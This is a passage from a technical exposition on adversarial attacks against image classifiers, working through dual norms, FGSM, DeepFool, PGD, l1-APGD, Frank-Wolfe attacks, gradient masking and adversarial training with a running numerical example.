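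The success of so crude a method has been taken as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. This stops being true at larger budgets. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets between 2 and 32 color steps. A linear score would have moved sixteen times as far at 32 steps as at 2, and far more images should have changed class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) likewise reports that on some datasets the method failed on some images even with a very large epsilon.

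The sign rule also discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the pattern of signs for the 3-versus-7 model doesn't look related to 3s and 7s. Lyu and colleagues made l_2 perturbations for a different digit classifier and magnified them tenfold. They could then see a 2 losing its bottom corner to become a 7, and a 3 closing up into an 8. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the norms.

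The names of the related methods are easy to confuse. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) uses "fast gradient method" for the l_2 version, which normalizes the gradient. The "Fast Gradient Value" method in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) uses the gradient's actual values instead of their signs. A perturbation that is a fixed multiple of the raw gradient shrinks when the model is confident, because the loss gradient shrinks, even if the model is no harder to fool. Using the signs or the normalized gradient avoids this, apart from rounding errors.

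### Zeros and ties

The formula divides by zero if every entry of g is zero, which happens in practice. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) attack networks that color gray images. They look for the input change that moves the output farthest from the original, measured by squared distance. This distance is zero at the starting point and can't be lower, so its gradient there is zero. They therefore compute the gradient at a random nearby point instead.

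When a single entry of the gradient is zero, the attacker has a choice about how to change the corresponding input coordinate only under an l_infinity budget. Lyu and colleagues define sign(0) as 0, which leaves that coordinate unchanged. In a nonlinear model, changing it might help or hurt the attack.

Entries close to zero are more common than exact zeros. If g_3 were 0.001, the sign rule would raise x_3 by the full 0.1, and if it were −0.001, the rule would lower x_3 by 0.1. Choosing the wrong sign reduces the first-order gain by only 0.0002. A small rounding error can therefore change the perturbation a lot while barely changing its estimated effect. For finite p above 1, the best perturbation has no such jumps because it varies continuously with the gradient wherever the gradient is nonzero.

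Under an l_1 budget, more than one perturbation can be the most damaging when entries of the gradient g tie for the largest absolute value. If g were (3, −12, 0, 12), either raising x_4 by 0.1 or lowering x_2 by 0.1 would gain 1.2. Roth and colleagues split the budget equally among the tied inputs, as does the widely used attack library CleverHans.

The l_1 rule in the paper by Lyu and colleagues needs correcting. It assigns the full epsilon to every input whose gradient entry equals the maximum, so the perturbation exceeds the budget when entries tie. It also omits the absolute value and the sign. These omissions don't affect the result for the example gradient, because its largest entry in absolute value is positive. For −g = (−3, 4, 0, −12), however, the rule would raise x_2 and gain 0.4, while lowering x_4 would gain 1.2.

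### The cost of a mismatched direction

According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Kurakin and colleagues proposed a "Fast Gradient L-infinity" method that rescales the gradient to fit the budget by dividing it by its l_infinity norm. In the example, this gives 0.1·g/12 = (0.025, −0.033, 0, 0.1), which raises the score by 1.41, while the sign vector raises it by 1.9. The rescaled gradient raises the score less because it moves x_1 by only a quarter of what the budget allows and x_2 by only a third.

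Under an l_1 budget, the rescaled gradient is 0.1·g/19. It gains 0.89 instead of 1.2 because it uses 7/19 of the budget on x_1 and x_2, where each unit of change gains less.

Both times the attacker gets 74% of the possible gain. This is no coincidence, because in either budget the plain gradient achieves the fraction

||g||_2² / (||g||_1 · ||g||_infinity)

of the best gain. For a gradient of 3,072 independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the fraction is about a third. The lowest possible value is 2/(1 + √d), which is 3.5% for CIFAR-10. Anyone who tests a model with such an attack can conclude that it is much more robust than it is.

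The reverse mismatch is to use the sign vector under an l_2 budget. In the example, the sign vector (1, −1, 0, 1) has length √3, so scaling it to length 0.1 gives a gain of 1.10 instead of 1.3. Changing the zero entry to 1 would not affect the gain under an l_infinity budget, but here it lengthens the vector to 2 and reduces the gain to 0.95.

If g has no zero entries, the share of the l_2 gain that the sign vector keeps is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which Mehouachi and Jabari write as

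||g||_1 / (||g||_2 · √d)

The cosine of the angle between the sign vector and the gradient is ||g||_1/(√d ||g||_2), where d is the number of inputs. It is about 0.8 when the gradient's entries are normally distributed and approaches 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10, when one entry dominates. The square of ||g||_1/||g||_2 can be read as the effective number of inputs that matter, which is 2.1 in the example. The angle between the best l_p perturbation and the gradient grows steadily as p increases from 2. In the example, when the perturbations are rescaled to the same l_2 norm, the l_3 perturbation keeps 97% of the l_2 gain and the sign vector keeps 84%. One explanation of why training on single-step attacks sometimes fails relies on this widening angle.

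Erdemir and colleagues write the standard attack step as the gradient divided by its l_p norm, which is the steepest direction only for p = 2. Their experiments do use p = 2, but with weighted budgets of the form ||A·delta||_2 ≤ epsilon, and for these the steepest direction is

delta = epsilon · (A^T·A)^(−1)·g / ||A^(−T)·g||_2

Suppose again that changes to x_4 count four times as much as the others. With epsilon = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.051, −0.069, 0, 0.013), which gains 0.58. The plain gradient, rescaled to fit, gains only 0.35, because it still changes x_4 the most, and that change now uses more of the budget. Repeating the step wouldn't help on a linear score, since rescaling keeps delta on the line through g. The weighted perturbations that Erdemir and colleagues trained on were therefore probably weaker than their budgets allowed.

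### The distance to the decision boundary

So far the budget was fixed and the attacker wanted the largest effect. An attacker can also fix the effect and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. In a linear model with margin m, reaching the boundary between two classes requires g · delta = −m. By Hölder's inequality, |g · delta| is at most ||g||_q·||delta||_p, so

||delta||_p ≥ |m| / ||g||_q

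and the steepest direction, scaled to this length, reaches the boundary exactly. With m = 2.6, the distance is 2.6/19 ≈ 0.137 in the l_infinity norm, 2.6/13 = 0.2 in the l_2 norm and 2.6/12 ≈ 0.217 in the l_1 norm. Anything slightly longer changes the prediction.

Written out, the smallest perturbation is

delta_i = −m · sign(g_i) · |g_i|^(q−1) / ||g||_q^q

Balda and colleagues derive the same minimum distance, but their printed formula for the perturbation has the exponent q − 1 in the denominator where it should have q. This makes the perturbation too long by a factor of ||g||_q. In the l_2 version of the example, its length would be 2.6 instead of 0.2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the correct formula.

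The DeepFool attack applies this formula to neural networks repeatedly. It replaces the score with its first-order approximation, moves to the nearest point where the approximation is zero, computes a new gradient there, and continues until the prediction changes. With a single input variable, this is Newton's method for finding a root. For example, if the score is t² − 4 and the attack starts at t = 3, the nearest boundary is at t = 2. The steps lead to 2.167, 2.006 and then 2.00001, each still short of the boundary. DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

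Curvature in the other direction makes the attack overshoot. If the score is 4 − t² and t starts at 1, the first step moves t to 2.5. The prediction has changed, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation of 1.5, when 1 would have been enough. "DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" says that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

With several classes, DeepFool computes the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves toward the nearest boundary. The nearest one can depend on the norm. We can add a third class C to the example, where the margin over C is 2.4 and its gradient is (5, 5, 5, 5).

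| Norm | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 0.137 | 0.12 |
| l_2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| l_1 | 0.217 | 0.48 |

An l_infinity attacker should aim for C, which is moderately sensitive to every input. Attackers under the other two budgets should aim for B. An attack that chose the rival using the l_2 norm would pick B, and if it then took an l_infinity step, it would need a perturbation 14% larger than necessary.

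Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were on average 3.5 to 5 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 25 times smaller for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. Recomputing the gradient surely helped, but the comparison also favored DeepFool because it measured both attacks in the l_2 norm, for which the sign vector is the wrong direction, and used a single epsilon per network for the sign method. That epsilon was the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so the sign method changed many images more than it needed to.

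### Budgets that combine several limits

A real attacker may face limits that no single norm describes. The general tool is the support function of the set S of allowed perturbations, the largest inner product with g over the set:

h_S(g) = sup of g · delta over all delta in S

If S is an l_p ball of radius epsilon, the largest rise is epsilon·||g||_q. But S can be any set, and if it isn't symmetric, the largest rise and the largest fall can differ. In the example, if x_4 is already at its maximum, an l_infinity attacker with epsilon = 0.1 can raise the score by at most 0.7 but may still be able to lower it by 1.9.

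Suppose an attacker can choose between an l_infinity budget of 0.1 and an l_1 budget of 0.2. The allowed set is the union of the two balls, and its support function is the larger of the two balls' support functions. The budgets give 1.9 and 2.4 separately, so the union gives 2.4. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses this idea to build an attack for networks. At each step, the attack tries the steepest direction for every norm and keeps the result with the highest loss, evaluated on the network itself.

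On a linear score, mixing the two attacks is no better than using the stronger one alone. If the attacker uses a share b of the first budget and 1 − b of the second, the gain is at most 1.9·b + 2.4·(1 − b), which never exceeds 2.4. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that a linear classifier that withstands a union of l_p budgets also withstands such mixtures, and reports the same behavior in networks trained on CIFAR-10. However, mixing an l_infinity perturbation with a rotation and shift of the image produced a stronger attack, even against linear models. The averaging argument assumes that half a perturbation has half the effect, which need not be true of a rotation. An attacker who may use both l_p budgets in full gains 1.9 + 2.4 = 4.3.

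When both limits apply at once, the allowed set is the intersection of the balls. No input may change by more than 0.1, and the changes may total at most 0.2. The most damaging perturbation changes x_4 by 0.1, its limit, and x_2 by the remaining 0.1, for a gain of 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. This is less than either budget allows alone, so taking the smaller of the two single-budget values would overestimate the threat.

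Splitting the gradient proves that 1.6 is the maximum. Write g = u + v. For any delta that satisfies both limits,

g · delta = u · delta + v · delta ≤ 0.1·||u||_1 + 0.2·||v||_infinity

Every split gives a valid upper bound, and by convex duality the best split gives the exact value for any two norm balls. Here the best split is u = (0, 0, 0, 8) and v = (3, −4, 0, 4), which gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. To overcome the margin of 2.6 and reach the boundary, both limits would have to grow by a factor of 2.6/1.6, or about 1.63.

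An attacker who can change any two inputs by up to 0.1 each can also gain at most 1.6. More generally, an l_infinity limit of epsilon combined with an l_1 limit of k·epsilon has the same support function as a limit that allows any k inputs to change by up to epsilon each. Its value at the gradient is epsilon times the sum of the k largest absolute gradient entries. L_0, the number of altered inputs, has no dual norm, but the support function still applies if the size of each change is also limited.

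Balda and colleagues derive a version for color images in which the attacker may alter only one pixel, by up to epsilon in each of its three color values. The attacker does best to choose the pixel whose three gradient entries have the largest l_1 norm and to change each color value by epsilon in the direction of its entry's sign. A pixel with entries (5, 5, 5) is therefore a better target than one with entries (12, 0, 0), although an attacker with an l_1 budget would choose the second.

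## Attacks that take many gradient steps

A network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the steepest direction at the original image may be a poor one once the perturbation reaches half its allowed size. Most strong attacks therefore take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It is called "descent" because optimization usually minimizes a function, but an attacker uses it to increase the loss.

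### The norm enters twice

Croce and Hein split each iteration of PGD into two operations. The attacker first moves the current input x_t a distance eta in a direction s, which depends on the gradient there:

u = x_t + eta · s(gradient at x_t)

The point u may lie outside the set S of allowed inputs, so the attacker replaces it with its projection, the nearest point in S.

Duality determines the direction s, which is the sign vector for an l_infinity budget and the normalized gradient for an l_2 budget. The projection depends on the shape of S, but it usually finds the nearest point in Euclidean distance, whatever p is. Under an l_infinity budget, the projection clips every entry of delta to the range from −epsilon to epsilon. Under an l_2 budget, it shortens delta to length epsilon if delta is too long. Under an l_1 budget, it subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every entry,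 setting any that would become negative to zero.

For a linear score, the direction s never changes, so the attack is Euclidean gradient ascent on s · delta. It approaches a perturbation in S that maximizes s · delta, but this perturbation may not maximize g · delta, which is the attacker's goal.

If s is the plain gradient, the two solutions agree for every convex budget. In the example with g = (3, −4, 0, 12) and an l_infinity budget of 0.1, a single step along the plain gradient gained at most 1.41 of a possible 1.9. Repeated steps with clipping reach the full 1.9. If each step moves x_4 by 0.025, x_4 reaches its limit after 4 steps, x_2 after 12 and x_1 after 16. Sign steps of 0.025 bring all three coordinates to their limits in 4 steps. But under an l_2 budget of 0.1, sign steps never reach the possible gain of 1.3, because they lead to the best perturbation for the sign vector, which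 gains 1.10.

Following the steepest-ascent direction gives the correct perturbation when p is 1, 2 or infinity and there is no box constraint. For other values of p, combining it with a Euclidean projection gives a slightly wrong one. With p = 3, the attack ends with entries proportional to |g_i|^(1/4) when they should be proportional to |g_i|^(1/2). In the example, the resulting gain is 1.41, slightly below the maximum of 1.44.

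Steepest-ascent steps have a fixed length, whereas plain gradient steps can shrink by many orders of magnitude when the model is confident. Plain gradient ascent is also slow when the gradient's entries differ widely in size.

### Why changing one coordinate per step works badly

Under an l_1 budget, the steepest direction puts the whole step on the coordinate with the largest gradient entry. Croce and Hein consider this unsuitable for attacks with few iterations. Their usual CIFAR-10 budget is 12, and no pixel value can change by more than 1, so an attack that uses the full budget must change at least twelve values. Each step changes one value and requires a full gradient computation.

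The box constraint can also stop the attack. The example input is x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1), with a margin of 2.6 and an l_1 budget of 0.6. The attack should first lower x_4, which can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches zero. This lowers the margin by 1.2. The gradient of a linear score doesn't change, so every later step selects x_4 again and the projection cancels it. Five sixths of the budget remains unused, and the prediction doesn't change.

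On a neural network, the gradient does change between steps, so the rule may select a different coordinate. But it still doesn't account for whether that coordinate has any room left to move.

### Filling the budget inside the box

Croce and Hein derive the steepest direction for the real budget, the intersection of the l_1 ball and the box. For each coordinate, let r_i be the room it has in the direction the attacker wants. This is x_i if the attacker wants to lower the value and 1 − x_i if the attacker wants to raise it. The attacker sorts the coordinates by |g_i|, largest first, and changes each by its full r_i until the budget runs out. The last coordinate gets whatever remains. (The printed proposition sorts the coordinates in the opposite order, but its proof has the right one.)

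This is optimal because a unit of budget used on coordinate i changes the score by |g_i|, so moving budget from a coordinate with a larger |g_i| to one with a smaller |g_i| reduces the change in the score.

In the example, the attacker lowers x_4 by 0.1 and uses the remaining 0.5 to raise x_2. The margin falls by 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2, which is enough to change the prediction. Ignoring the box, the dual norm would give a drop of 12 × 0.6 = 7.2. An attacker who wanted to raise the margin could achieve the full 7.2, because x_4 has enough room to increase. The box also increases the l_1 change needed to reach the decision boundary from 0.217 to 0.45, made up of 0.1 on x_4 and 0.35 on x_2.

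A formula like the dual norm gives the same maximum. For any number lambda of at least zero,

largest change ≤ lambda · epsilon + sum over i of r_i · max(|g_i| − lambda, 0)

Lambda can be read as a gain per unit of budget. The first term applies that gain to the whole budget, and the second adds the excess from each coordinate where |g_i| is larger than lambda. The bound is exact for the best lambda, which is 4 in the example and gives 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2. If every coordinate has enough room, setting lambda to the largest |g_i| recovers epsilon times the l_infinity norm of the gradient.

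The best perturbation on an image therefore changes more than one value, but still very few. Croce and Hein calculate that it changes 24.7 values on average for a budget of 12, if pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each value can then move by one half on average before it reaches 0 or 1, so the number of changes is about twice the budget. Pixel values in real images are not spread evenly. A mostly black or white image could need as few as 12 changes if the useful ones all moved values toward the opposite extreme, or far more if they moved values toward the nearer one.

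### SLIDE and l_1-APGD

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* had already introduced a practical remedy, an attack called SLIDE. Each step moves the k coordinates with the largest gradient entries by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. The default k is 1% of the input, or 31 values on CIFAR-10, which is close to the 25 that Croce and Hein later calculated. When they varied k, 1% worked best on average, but the best setting differed between classifiers.

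SLIDE also uses an approximate projection. It projects onto the l_1 ball and then clips the result to the box, which can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose a step in the example raises x_2 by 0.6 and lowers x_4 by 0.6. Projecting onto the l_1 ball of radius 0.6 reduces both changes to 0.3, and clipping then cuts the change in x_4 to 0.1. The total change is then 0.4, and the margin falls by 2.4, just short of the 2.6 needed.

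The exact projection accounts for the limits when computing how much to subtract. The resulting perturbation changes x_2 by 0.5 and x_4 by 0.1, which uses the whole budget and lowers the margin by 3.2. More steps would eventually close the gap on this linear score, but an attack on a network has a limited number of steps. Croce and Hein show that the exact projection needs only a sort and a pass through the coordinates, about as much work as projecting onto the l_1 ball alone. In their simulations, the approximation left the perturbation far inside the ball when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, as SLIDE's steps do.

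Their own attack, l_1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adjusts k, the number of coordinates it moves in each step, as it runs. It begins by moving a fifth of all values at once, which is 614 on CIFAR-10. This step is far from the steepest direction, but it lets the attack explore quickly. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts how many values the best perturbation so far changes and sets k to two thirds of that number. By the last iterations k is usually around 25, although the method doesn't require this.

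The step size follows the same schedule. It starts at epsilon, and the attack divides it by 1.5 whenever k has nearly stopped falling, down to a minimum of epsilon/10. If k is still falling, the step size returns to epsilon and the attack resumes from the best point so far. The full version also runs the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3 epsilon and the next 30% in one of radius 2 epsilon, then projects onto the ball of radius epsilon. It starts with larger balls because the best perturbations tend to lie on the edges of the l_1 ball, which are hard to reach from inside it but lie in the interior of a larger ball.

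Croce and Hein compared the attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images, 100 iterations and an l_1 budget of 12. They also ran the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps a change if the loss rises. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models, named after the researchers who trained them.

| Model | No attack | SLIDE | l_1-APGD | Square Attack |
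|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein (trained against l_1) | 87.1 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 71.8 |
| Augustin et al. (l_2) | 91.1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 56.8 |
| Rice et al. (l_2) | 89.1 | 32.3 | 27.1 | 50.3 |
| Carmon et al. (l_infinity) | 90.3 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 34.5 |
| Xiao et al. | 79.4 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 20.2 |

On eleven of the twelve models, accuracy was 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points lower under l_1-APGD than under SLIDE. Most of this difference is probably due to better optimization in general, since the two attacks differ in projection, sparsity and step size. Running SLIDE with the exact projection improved it only slightly.

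The exception is the model by Xiao and colleagues, the defense described earlier that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. Its gradient gives little information about where adversarial examples are, a problem called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Three other gradient attacks did much worse than l_1-APGD and left the model's accuracy above 72%, while the Square Attack cut it to 20.2%. So the fact that SLIDE beat l_1-APGD on this model is weak evidence about which attack chooses better directions.

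Even the lower numbers in the table overstate robustness, because an attack can miss an adversarial example. With ten random restarts, SLIDE reduced the accuracy of the Rice model from 32.3% to 28.1%. l_1-APGD, run with five restarts for each of two losses, reduced it to 24.2%.

The l_1 version of AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, combines these l_1-APGD runs with the Square Attack and with FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. In Croce and Hein's larger comparison, it matched or beat the combined result of five other attacks on eight of the twelve models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles entirely from attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest perturbation. A single run of such an attack shows how accuracy falls as epsilon grows, while PGD needs a new run for each epsilon. They tested their l_1 ensemble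 on 13 defenses that they had not used to choose the ensembles. It matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of them with 4,000 passes through the model per image, and on all 13 with 12,000.

### Frank-Wolfe attacks

PGD needs a projection, which is easy to compute for p = 1, 2 and infinity and less convenient for values in between. A Frank-Wolfe attack avoids it. The method comes from a 1956 paper by Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe on quadratic programming. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current point and finds the perturbation v in the whole budget that maximizes its inner product with that gradient. The new perturbation is a weighted average of the old one and v:

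new delta = (1 − w) · delta + w · v

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Both delta and v satisfy the budget, and the set of perturbations that satisfy it is convex, so their weighted average satisfies it too. Each step moves toward the steepest-ascent solution v, and the method uses no measure of distance other than the l_p norm. On a linear score, one step with w = 1 gives the exact optimum for any p, including p = 3, where PGD with Euclidean projection did not reach it.

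Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use a version called Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which Boreiko and colleagues developed. It includes the box constraint and works for any finite p above 1. The size of the change to coordinate i is

min(r_i, c · |g_i|^(q−1))

where r_i is again the available room and c is the number that makes the perturbation use the whole budget. This is the steepest-ascent formula with a cap on each entry. When some entries reach their caps, c rises and the others receive more.

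Without the box, an attack with an l_2 budget of 0.2 would lower the example input's margin by exactly 2.6 and reach the boundary. This would require x_4 to fall by 0.185, but it can fall by only 0.1. The attacker uses the rest of the l_2 length, √(0.04 − 0.01) or about 0.173, on x_1 and x_2 in the ratio 3 to 4. The margin falls by 1.2 + 0.87 = 2.07, so the prediction does not change.

Duhme and colleagues used the method to study attacks with p between 1 and 2. They attacked nine image classifiers, of which five were convolutional networks (ResNets and VGGs) and four were transformers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of German traffic signs. They varied p in steps of 0.05 and chose epsilon separately for each p, model and dataset, so that every attack reduced accuracy to a third of its normal value. With a fixed epsilon, some attacks would have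 been more damaging than others. For p = 1 they used l_1-APGD.

They measured sparsity (how much of the change is concentrated in a few pixels) and smoothness (how much neighboring pixels change together). Sparsity had a peak near p = 1.3, although one would expect it to be greatest at p = 1. For adversarially trained models, this peak was the highest sparsity at any p. Smoothness rose with p and leveled off around p = 1.4. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was at p between 1.3 and 1.5, close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually somewhat higher for transformers.

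Duhme and colleagues attribute the sparsity result mainly to the change of algorithm at p = 1. On most models, l_1-APGD changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe did at p = 1.01, although the two budgets are almost the same. That explains the low sparsity at p = 1, but not why sparsity is higher at p = 1.3 than at p = 1.1, since Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced both results. For a linear score, the theory predicts that sparsity falls as p rises. At p = 1.01 the exponent q − 1 is 100, so a gradient entry 10% smaller than the largest produces a change tens of thousands of times smaller, unless the change at the largest entry has reached its cap. Either the networks' curvature has a large effect here or the attack has trouble optimizing when p is close to 1. Duhme and colleagues do report numerical instability below p = 1.01.

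Part of the rise in smoothness with p may reflect smaller perturbations. The smoothness measures compare a perturbation with a blurred or locally averaged copy of itself and depend on its size, so doubling the perturbation makes it count as less smooth. The sparse attacks at small p probably need a larger l_2 change to do the same damage.

### Step size and curvature

The step size must be chosen separately from the direction. Sign steps have the same length however small the gradient becomes, so they can jump back and forth across a maximum. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel value and peaks 0.05 above the original. With steps of 0.1, the attack alternates between 0 and 0.1 above the original, always 0.05 from the peak. Halving the step size would take it to the peak. Very small steps can leave most of the budget unused. For example, under an l_infinity budget of epsilon, ten steps of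 epsilon/100 change each pixel by at most a tenth of the budget.

In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun (2026) compares several step rules outside image classification. The attacks target neural operators, which are networks that predict the solution of a differential equation from an input function, such as the initial state of a fluid. Each attack searches for an input on which the outputs of the network and a conventional numerical solver differ most. The step rules use either the raw gradient or the steepest-ascent direction, and they either add a step to the current perturbation and project the result, or replace the perturbation with a new one of full size.

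The names suggest a test of whether the dual direction helps, but the experiments can't provide one. The two fluid problems use l_2 budgets, for which the steepest direction is the gradient divided by its length. The raw and steepest versions of "replace" are then identical, and the two versions of "add" differ only in step length. In a third problem, the flow of liquid through a porous material, the attacker can only switch coefficients between 3 and 12. Every switch has the same size, so both rules rank the switches identically. (Sun's main text calls the raw "add" rule standard PGD. Standard l_infinity PGD takes sign steps, however, so it belongs with the steepest rules, as Sun's appendix acknowledges.)

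In the experiments, "replace" did better on one equation and "add" on the other. "Replace" with the steepest direction is the same as a Frank-Wolfe step with w = 1, so it spends the entire budget in the direction given by the current gradient. On Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid, "replace" reached a strong attack within a few steps and ended with a disagreement of 7.07, compared with 6.34 for "add". On the Navier-Stokes equations in two dimensions, a close examination of only three inputs found that "add" reached 255 on average and "replace" 85. After reaching the edge of the budget, "add" gained another 43, while "replace" lost 51.

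Sun also measured the disagreement along paths between the two attacks' final perturbations. For Burgers' equation, it never fell more than 3% below the weaker attack's result, which suggests a broad region of bad inputs. For Navier-Stokes, it was mostly far below the level that "add" had reached. The region is narrow, so a full-sized step in the direction that is best at one point can easily miss it. The dual norm gives the correct rate of increase at the starting point in both problems, but for Navier-Stokes that rate is a poor predictor of the disagreement after a full-sized step.

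### Misleading gradients

Gradient masking is harder to detect than a bad step size because the attack appears to run normally. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a recent case in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when it guessed the right class, and compared them with conventionally trained networks of the same design.

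On CIFAR-10, PGD with an l_2 budget of 7 (14 times the usual budget) left the reinforcement-learned network with 55.77% accuracy and the conventional one with 5.00%. This advantage almost disappeared under l_infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255, where the two networks scored 15.76% and 13.35%.

Every perturbation in the l_infinity budget of 8/255 has an l_2 norm of at most 1.74, so it also lies inside an l_2 ball of radius 2. The first network therefore can't be fragile to l_infinity changes within that budget and robust to l_2 changes of norm up to 2. Yet l_2 PGD with a budget of 2 left the network with 69.05% accuracy, which means that for more than half of the test images it missed an adversarial example inside the l_2 ball.

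Two further results from Zou and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. As the l_2 PGD budget grew from 0.25 to 2, the reinforcement-learned network's accuracy fell only from 74.98% to 69.05%, while the conventional network's fell from 74.88% to 17.59%. Adversarial examples made by attacking the conventional network with a budget of 7 reduced the reinforcement-learned network's accuracy to 8.29%, far below its 55.77% under a direct attack with the same budget.

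Zou and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples still exist and that reinforcement learning only makes them harder to find. They attribute this difficulty to small, unstable gradients. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the conventional network and about −0.2 for the network trained with reinforcement learning. They argue that l_infinity PGD is less affected because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

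Instability is a plausible cause, but small gradients alone shouldn't favor the sign rule, because l_2 PGD divides the gradient by its length and so also ignores its size. The cause may instead be a small constant that is often included in code for l_2 steps to avoid division by zero. Sun's version, for example, adds one to the gradient's length before dividing. If the model is so confident that the gradient is much shorter than this constant, an l_2 step barely moves the input, while a sign step still moves it by the full amount. This would be consistent with accuracy staying near 70% for budgets up to 2. Repeating the l_2 attack on the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss would help to separate the two explanations, since the margin's gradient doesn't shrink merely because the model is confident.

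## Gradient norms in training and as a measure of vulnerability

Developers can use the dual norm to make a model harder to attack. Adversarial training, the most common defense, perturbs each training input to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. To first order, this is the same as training on the original input with a penalty on the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input.

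### From attacked examples to a gradient penalty

Adversarial training minimizes the average, over the training data, of the worst-case loss

max of L(x + delta) over all delta with ||delta||_p ≤ epsilon

The steepest-ascent direction raises the first-order approximation of L by epsilon times the dual norm of the gradient, so the worst-case loss is approximately

L(x) + epsilon · ||gradient of L at x||_q

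Training against l_infinity perturbations therefore corresponds to an l_1 penalty on the loss gradient, and training against l_2 perturbations to an l_2 penalty. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, equate the average of this penalty over the data with total variation, a measure of roughness from image processing.

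Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the clean loss and the loss after a sign attack. Only the attacked half contributes a penalty, so the weight falls to epsilon/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for every norm. They also point out that the l_2 case is older than the study of adversarial examples. In 1991, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed penalizing the input gradient to improve accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation, because one backward pass computes the gradient and another computes how the penalty depends on the weights. (Their penalty squares the norm, which puts more weight on large gradients.)

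Finlay and colleagues avoid the extra backward pass by estimating the dual norm from two values of the loss:

||gradient of L||_q ≈ (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h

Here d is the steepest-ascent direction with l_p norm 1, and h is 0.001. If h were epsilon, the penalized loss would equal L(x + epsilon·d), the loss in single-step adversarial training. The two methods therefore differ only if the loss is nonlinear between x and x + epsilon·d.

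This curvature can matter even when the scores are linear. In the four-coordinate example, with A as the correct class, the margin is 2.6 and the loss is 0.072. An l_infinity attack of size 0.1 lowers the margin to 0.7 and raises the loss to 0.403. The loss gradient has an l_1 norm of 1.31, so the first-order formula gives only 0.072 + 0.131 = 0.203. This is too low because the cross-entropy loss gets steeper as the margin falls. For an attack of size 0.01, the formula is nearly exact, giving 0.085 when the true loss is 0.086.

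### The exact result for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, putting the penalty inside the loss makes the result exact. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let the score be w · x, and let the loss be a function of the margin y·(w · x) that never increases as the margin grows. The loss is then highest where the margin is lowest, and by Hölder's inequality the lowest margin is

y·(w · x) − epsilon·||w||_q

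In the example, the attack reduces the margin to 2.6 − 0.1 × 19 = 0.7. Because the penalty is inside the loss, it has little effect on examples with large margins. If the margin were 12, the same attack would reduce it to 10.1 and raise the loss by less than 0.0001. An ordinary weight penalty would add the same amount to the loss however well the model classified an example.

Awasthi and colleagues use the formula to study which norm of the weights a developer should limit. They consider all linear classifiers with ||w||_s at most W and bound how well these can fit random labels under attack, a quantity that controls the gap between training and test error. With n training examples, the attack adds at most

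epsilon · W/(2√n) · max(d^(1/q − 1/s), 1)

The factor involving d disappears if s is at most q. For l_infinity attacks, q is 1, so the developer should limit the l_1 norm of the weights. Limiting the l_2 norm instead makes the added term √d times larger, or 55 times for CIFAR-10, because weights with l_2 norm W can have an l_1 norm of √d·W. A matching lower bound shows that no proof can remove this dependence on dimension.

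### The gradient norm of a single image

Finlay and colleagues also use the dual norm to compare the vulnerability of images. If the model misclassifies an image once its loss reaches some value L_0, the first-order estimate of the smallest successful perturbation is

(L_0 − L(x)) / ||gradient of L at x||_q

With two classes, L_0 is log 2, or 0.693. In the example, the l_infinity estimate is (0.693 − 0.072)/1.31 = 0.47, more than three times the true distance of 0.137. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the true distance unchanged but raises the estimate to several hundred million. The margin divided by the dual norm of its own gradient is 0.137 before and after the scaling, so it is a better measure of vulnerability.

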